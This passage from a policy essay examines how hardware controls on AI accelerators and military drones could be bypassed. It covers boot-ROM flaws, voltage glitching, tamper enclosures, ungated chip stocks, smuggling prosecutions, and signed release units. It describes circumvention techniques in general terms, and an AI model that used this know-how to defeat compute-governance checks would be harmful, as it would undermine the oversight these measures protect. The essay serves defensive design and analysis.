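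HotHardware's *Every Nintendo Switch Now Hackable Thanks To An Unpatchable NVIDIA Tegra Exploit* put the number of affected consoles at around 15 million. Tom's Hardware's *Reported Nvidia Tegra X1-Based Vulnerability Affects Every Nintendo Switch Made To Date* reported that both groups said consoles already sold could not be fixed, though Nintendo could correct the fault in later batches. An army that found such a flaw in its drones would have to replace the computer in every one. Until it did, requiring more signers would not help, because the flaw lets an attacker skip the step that counts signatures.

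Makers can repair a flaw in code they can update, but the owner has to install the repair. One such flaw, the faulty signature check in AMD's processors, let Google researchers make their own microcode. *EntrySign* (2026), a notice from the makers of Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, says the flaw affects five generations of processors, Zen 1 to Zen 5. A complete fix requires new startup firmware from each machine's manufacturer, not just an operating-system update.

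INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a medium severity score of 6.4 and notes that an attacker needs administrator rights on the machine (*CVE-2024-36347*, 2025). That requirement protects a company from outsiders, but a general's technicians already have those rights. If he finds a flaw like this useful, he can also tell them not to install the fix. The signers could press him to install it by requiring it in the next operating licence, unless the flaw also lets him bypass the licence.

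### Faults and separate checking chips

A chip with correct boot code can still fail if someone disturbs it while it runs. Microsoft's Xbox One console, released in 2013, resisted public attempts to break its hardware protection for more than a decade, though weapons often stay in service for longer than that. At a conference in 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a voltage-based attack on the console's boot ROM, which TechSpot calls the first public, reproducible breach of its defences. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* describes the attack as unpatchable, but complex, impractical for widespread use and limited to the original model.

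Fault injection is usually harder to repeat across a fleet than an attack on a flaw in boot code. Once somebody publishes a way to exploit a boot-code flaw, it works on every chip with that ROM. An injected fault affects only one start of one machine. Unless the attacker uses it to make a lasting change, he has to fit equipment to each drone or repeat the attack every time the drone starts. A general might accept that work for 20 drones but not for 20,000.

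Some devices check firmware with a separate security chip, and attackers can target that chip or its connection to the processor. MITRE's entry includes Siemens' S7-1500 industrial controllers. Researchers found that the security chips in these controllers all held the same secret material, so an attacker could use the chip from one controller to produce altered firmware that another would accept. A firmware gate avoids this mistake because it stores only public keys. But if its checking chip only sends the main processor a message that the firmware is valid, an attacker with access to the wiring may be able to forge that message.

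Petrie and Aarne warn that hardware added after manufacture may be easier to separate from the accelerator than circuits inside it. Signals that stay within the accelerator chip are much harder to change. The best place for the gate is therefore on that chip, even though a separate chip would be easier for outsiders to audit and for a rival supplier to make.

### Repeating the check

Chip designers often defend against faults by repeating an important step, either one after another or in parallel, and stopping if the results disagree. Suppose that one attempted fault fools a single check with probability q = 1/1,000, and that an attacker can make one attempt a second. He succeeds after about 1,000 seconds on average, or 17 minutes. If r independent checks must all fail during the same start, the average number of attempts is

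1/qʳ.

Two checks raise the average to a million seconds, or nearly 12 days, and three raise it to about 32 years.

In practice, checks are seldom fully independent. One disturbance may disrupt two copies of the same circuit, especially if they run at the same time or share a power supply. Gaasedelen calls his Xbox One attack a double glitch, so a designer should not assume two checks are enough.

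Petrie's design for licensed accelerators uses much more repetition. He would spread thousands of small security blocks across each chip, each controlling some minor but essential operation, such as sending data left or right. A block stops its operation if it has no valid licence. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

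Petrie's design is meant to force an attacker to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control, whereas one successful attack is normally enough. The blocks would check at random times, so that one voltage pulse could not disrupt them all, and could reset their allowances if they detected a fault. Using several different block designs would prevent one flaw from unlocking the whole chip. Auditors would also have to confirm that every route through the chip passed several blocks, because otherwise a program could use only the unguarded routes. The design is intended to stop a secret project with a budget of $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips.

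Based on experience with smartcards and payment terminals, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers 40,000 transistors barely enough once each block includes defences against faults and against attackers who measure its power use. The blocks also have no protective wall around them. Larger blocks might still be feasible, since even at four times the size they would occupy only about 2% of an H100.

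The larger difficulty for a firmware gate is that the blocks check licences, not firmware. A general with current licences for his accelerators could defeat the boot check and load his own software, and the blocks would not stop him until the signers noticed and let the licences lapse. To protect the gate itself, a designer would have to spread the signature check across the chip in the same way, which would be harder because the blocks would all have to agree on which code the processor was running.

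### Sealed enclosures

Another defence is to keep tools away from the chip. Petrie and colleagues proposed an enclosure for AI accelerators that could be tamper-evident, so that an inspector can see if somebody has opened it, or tamper-responsive, so that it detects an attempt to open it and responds automatically.

Tamper evidence is cheaper and quicker to build, and probably needs no battery. Nuclear inspectors already use seals and continuous video, which Petrie and Aarne think would be fairly simple to adapt to data centres. They concede that people have apparently broken some Cold War seals, though doing so across a whole data centre would be hard to hide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that evidence of tampering is the right standard for treaties, as it is for the International Atomic Energy Agency. If a state attacks its own chips, other states will eventually find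 out and can respond.

A coup leaves much less time to act on tamper evidence. If a general breaks 1,000 seals on Monday and takes the capital on Wednesday, the evidence comes too late. It is more useful against a company executive who must keep his plan secret for months from employees, auditors and the police. Petrie and Aarne expect domestic offenders to be more like the executive. They point out that whistleblowers would deter a company from involving many people, though Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests involved dozens of employees.

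To stop an open attack, the enclosure has to detect tampering and respond to it. Its walls can contain a fine pattern of conductors whose electrical properties change if someone cuts or drills through them. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, voltage faults and sudden temperature changes. A battery keeps the sensors working while the machine is unplugged. Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the response, so that defeating one does not disable the system.

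The right response depends on what the enclosure protects. Wiping the keys is enough to protect encrypted weights, because the attacker gets an empty machine. A firmware gate has few secrets to wipe, and an empty machine may be exactly what the attacker wants. The enclosure therefore has to make the chip permanently unusable. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this:

- Charged capacitors send a destructive voltage through critical parts. This needs no change to the main chip, so manufacturers could add it to existing designs.
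- Thousands or millions of antifuses, one-way switches spread through the chip, change state and leave it unable to work. The chip's designer has to include them from the start.
- A small charge of nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, destroys part of the chip. Petrie and Aarne consider this option more experimental.

These mechanisms suit a data centre better than a drone. They must not destroy a drone's computer because of a hard landing or hot weather, but sensors that tolerate those conditions may also fail to detect a careful attacker. An enemy who learned to trigger the response remotely could disable a whole fleet.

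A battery-free alternative uses a physically unclonable function, or PUF, which derives a secret key from tiny physical differences between individual objects. Here the key would come from the electrical properties of the enclosure's wall. If someone damages the wall, the key changes, and the chip can no longer decrypt the firmware it needs to start. This works well for protecting a secret that exists only on that device, but less well for protecting a gate, because an attacker with one readable copy of the firmware can restart every chip he has opened. Petrie and Aarne note that a single employee of the manufacturer could leak such a copy.

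The strongest commercial enclosures protect cryptographic processors, such as those that handle keys for banks. The US government tests them under a standard called FIPS 140, whose highest rating is level 4. According to Petrie and Aarne, four devices held that rating in April 2025, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM processor. The makers of the four devices publish little about their defences, so outsiders find them hard to judge. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best enclosures, but can't say how much each additional device would cost to open. That cost matters most for the gate, because an attacker who wants to run his own software at scale must open many devices.

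### Cooling and repair

An AI accelerator is far harder to seal than the certified devices. NVIDIA's B200 can give off 1,200 watts of heat, about as much as a small electric heater, and the enclosure has to let that heat out while keeping out drills and probes. A wall between the chip and its cooling plate has to be very thin and conduct heat well, while a wall that also surrounds the cooling plate has to let air or liquid through. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting air through a metal foam that blocks any straight path to the chip. A liquid-cooled system could circulate its liquid in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass the heat to a second loop outside.

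Accelerators also break down, and the sensors in a sealed enclosure can't distinguish a technician who opens it for a repair from an attacker. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, nearly nine a day. It attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. Not all of these problems require a new part, but operators need a way to handle those that do.

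If each accelerator is sealed separately, a failure takes only that accelerator out of service. Sealing a whole rack is simpler to design, but if 5% of accelerators fail each year, a rack of 72 will lose three or four. The operator could include spares and keep the rack running until they are used up. According to Petrie and Aarne, this works better in NVIDIA's NVL72 racks, where accelerators communicate through central switches, than in Google's grids of chips, where one failure complicates the routes between the others. A larger enclosure also gives an attacker more surface to search for weaknesses and access to more accelerators if he gets in.

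Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would accept a 1–2% increase in data-centre costs in ordinary conditions, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with support from the highest level. An enclosure that made developers replace whole racks after minor faults could easily raise costs by more than 5%.

### Ungated accelerators already in use

All these defences protect chips that have a gate, but the world already has a large stock of accelerators without one. Advanced chips are too hard for an insider to make himself, but he can use the ungated ones for as long as they are worth running.

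Petrie and Aarne estimate that gated accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones at the frontier. They get this range by adding two estimates. The first, based on Epoch AI's figures, is that older chips stop being useful at the frontier 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation launches. The second is that changing all the leading designs would take one to four years. This is a rougher guess because NVIDIA does not publish its design schedules, though some sources say its major design changes take three years.

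The estimate depends on how quickly new computing power swamps the old. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of installed NVIDIA chips was growing by a factor of about 2.3 each year. Suppose that from some date every new chip has a gate, and that nobody retires the older chips. After t years, their share of the total is

S(t) = 1/2.3ᵗ.

The share is about 11% after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9. If growth slowed to a factor of 1.5 a year, the share would take about 5.4 years to fall to 11% and nearly eight to fall to 4%. Petrie and Aarne are unsure that growth can continue at the current rate beyond 2030, because data centres would begin to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity.

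The calculation also assumes that every major supplier adds a gate at about the same time. AMD, Google, Amazon, Intel and Huawei all design chips that compete with NVIDIA's. If one of them went on selling ungated chips, the ungated stock would keep growing.

Chips that can no longer compete in training the next leading model can still be dangerous. They can run last year's model or train a small image-recognition network. An insider who needs 10,000 accelerators to run automated hackers can use these chips even if they make up only 4% of the world's computing power. The displacement estimate is therefore a better guide to who can build the most capable AI than to who can use a finished one.

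Aarne and Petrie propose a census of ungated AI chips in data centres, using the chip makers' sales records. Inspectors would make random visits to check that owners had not combined registered chips into powerful unregistered clusters. Manufacturers could also recall some chips and add a gate. Aarne and Petrie expect good coverage because a small number of multinational companies own most of these chips, but they say it would be very hard to prove that no government had a secret data centre. Keeping chips apart is also becoming less effective as a safeguard. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents.

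### Smuggling and rival suppliers

Recent prosecutions suggest that accelerators are hard to track, even under export controls. In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people with illegally selling AI servers to Chinese customers. The prosecutors described a senior NVIDIA manager as the central figure in a scheme involving 130 servers with B300 chips, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). If each server held eight accelerators, as is common, the scheme involved about 1,040 accelerators.

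In a larger case that October, American authorities arrested the owner of a Californian computer company over servers containing $300 million worth of NVIDIA chips, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. Prosecutors say that he and others sent the servers through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork in 2023 and 2024. In one order, he allegedly paid about $7.6 million for 27 servers with H100s, or roughly $281,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or around 8,500 accelerators at eight per server.

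In March, US authorities charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting billions of dollars' worth of NVIDIA chips to China, and he pleaded not guilty. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) cites reports that US officials have pointed to gaps in NVIDIA's due diligence over smuggling. False paperwork could mislead a chip census, so inspectors should require each chip to authenticate with its private attestation key.

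An American official planning a coup could buy accelerators legally at home, without smugglers. But if a law required gates on all new accelerators, older ungated chips would become more valuable to anyone who wanted to avoid the signers, and the alleged smuggling schemes suggest that dealers can move thousands of chips. Gated chips would be less attractive to smuggle because, as Aarne and Petrie note, rules enforced by the chip itself still apply after it leaves the country.

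Foreign manufacturers could also supply ungated chips. In 2023 the Taiwanese company TSMC dominated the manufacture of the most advanced processors, and Samsung and Intel were the only other producers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that every hardware control depends on this concentration and warns that it may not last. It cites one assessment that Chinese manufacturing is generations behind in key areas and another that describes Chinese chips approaching parity with recent Western designs. It also cites a model in which excessively strict export controls speed up a rival's own innovation. A mandatory gate controlled by Western signers could have the same effect, and any accelerators that Chinese factories then sold without the gate would be available as replacements.

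### Swapping a drone's computer

Hardware is easier to replace in weapons. The Jetson Orin in the Zaporizhzhia drone was a commercial product, and the drone's makers chose it without NVIDIA's help. If it had included a gate, they could have picked another module. Recognising vehicles takes so little computing power that many small boards could do it, including boards built around phone processors.

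Soldiers in Ukraine also routinely change the software on commercial drones. Russian developers have distributed modified firmware, called 1001, for drones made by the Chinese company DJI, and Russian forces have used it at the front. It removes limits set by DJI, such as the one on altitude. The case shows that skilled people will do this work for a military cause, and that a manufacturer far from the front can do little to prevent it. But DJI never designed its drones to withstand an army, so the case is not evidence that a well-made gate would fail.

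Aarne and Petrie raise the possibility of putting their controls in military drones but call the idea quite speculative. Among other questions, they leave open how to join the gated "brain" to the rest of the machine so that nobody could easily swap it for an unrestricted chip during a war. They also see no simple way for a chip to detect that it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone carries parcels or bombs. A general could therefore fit armed drones with a computer approved for delivery drones, unless its approved software was useless for attacks.

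The work takes time. Suppose a technician needs two hours to replace a drone's computer, test it and reconnect it to the motors and cameras. A team of ten, each working eight hours a day, would convert 1,000 drones in 25 working days, or 100 drones in two and a half. The gate would give colleagues several weeks to notice a plan to seize control of a large fleet, but hardly any time if 100 drones were enough. A plotter who prepared the replacement computers in advance, under cover of an ordinary upgrade, would leave even fewer signs.

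### Making the other parts refuse

For the gate to survive a swap, the drone's other parts must refuse to work with an unknown computer. The most important is the release unit, the circuit that drops or detonates the weapon. It could authenticate the computer as follows:

1. During assembly, the release unit stores the public key of the drone's gated computer and locks that entry.
2. Before each release, the unit sends the computer a fresh random number N.
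3. The computer returns the release command C with the signature Sign(sk_d, H(C ‖ N)), where sk_d is its own private key.
4. The unit checks the signature and the number, and acts only if both are right.

A replacement computer does not have sk_d, so it can fly the drone but can't release the weapon. Replaying a recorded command doesn't work either, because the number changes each time. The gated computer must allow only approved software to use sk_d, or someone could load his own program on the original computer and have it sign commands.

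This arrangement stores a secret on the drone, which the signature check alone did not require. An attacker might extract sk_d from the chip and copy it to the replacement. The attacker would have to repeat the extraction for each drone if every drone has a different key, but with a shared key, one extraction would compromise the whole fleet, much as happened with the Siemens controllers' shared secret.

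The release unit must also be hard to replace, or the technician will swap both parts. Since the 1960s the United States has fitted many of its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, coded locks built into the weapon so that bypassing one would require difficult work on the warhead. A missile maker could similarly build the release unit into the warhead's fuze. A small drone carrying a grenade with a simple mechanical fuze has nowhere to build it in. Some drones can also do harm without a warhead, because their operators can crash them into a person or an engine. Authentication therefore protects missiles and large armed aircraft better than the cheapest drones.

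A lock is weaker on motors and sensors. The circuits that drive small electric motors usually accept simple signals that any computer can produce, and replacements cost little. A manufacturer could make motors that required signed commands, but a workshop could replace them with ordinary ones. The same lock would be much harder to remove from a large aircraft, whose engines and control surfaces are specially made.

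Sensors also need authentication because an attacker might leave the gated computer in place and feed it false images, so that it approves an attack on an armoured vehicle that isn't there. If the camera signed its images and the computer rejected any others, the attacker would have to tamper with the camera or place a false scene in front of its lens. The false scene would pass because the signature shows only which camera made an image.

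Every authenticated part complicates repairs. If a crash destroys a drone's computer, the army must register a new one with the release unit. If any technician can do this alone, the lock achieves nothing. If three signers must approve each repair, troops at the front will soon run out of working drones. The signers could instead approve a stock of spare computers in advance and put the spares' public keys on a signed list that every release unit accepts. Every spare would have a gate, so technicians could install any of them without being able to run unapproved software.

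### Replacement and encrypted weights

An insider can bypass the gate by moving to an ungated machine, but this doesn't let him decrypt a model. If the army's recogniser exists only in encrypted form, he can't run it on his new board, because the keyholders' procedure releases the key only to hardware that can prove it runs approved firmware. He then has to train his own model or adapt an open one, and make it work with the drone's cameras and controls.

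Once someone has leaked a readable copy of the weights, the insider can defeat both protections by loading it on ungated replacement machines, which require neither a key nor a signature. Only the difficulty of obtaining enough machines still slows him down.

Altering genuine chips can also defeat both threshold signing and secure boot. An insider who wants the weights may need to open only one enclosure, but to run 10,000 copies of an unapproved model, he has to open thousands of enclosures or find as many ungated chips.

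Aarne and Petrie would use encryption to make ungated hardware less useful. Approved devices would hold the weights of powerful models and would not send them to unapproved ones. If separate checks also confirmed that nobody was carrying out large training runs elsewhere, owners of ungated accelerators would have only older or weaker models. An insider who needs the best available AI would then have to obtain the weights as well as ungated chips. These measures would hardly affect the official who wants his drones to recognise buses, because he can have his own small model made. To stop him, the signers must rely on the release unit and on the people he needs to refit the drones.
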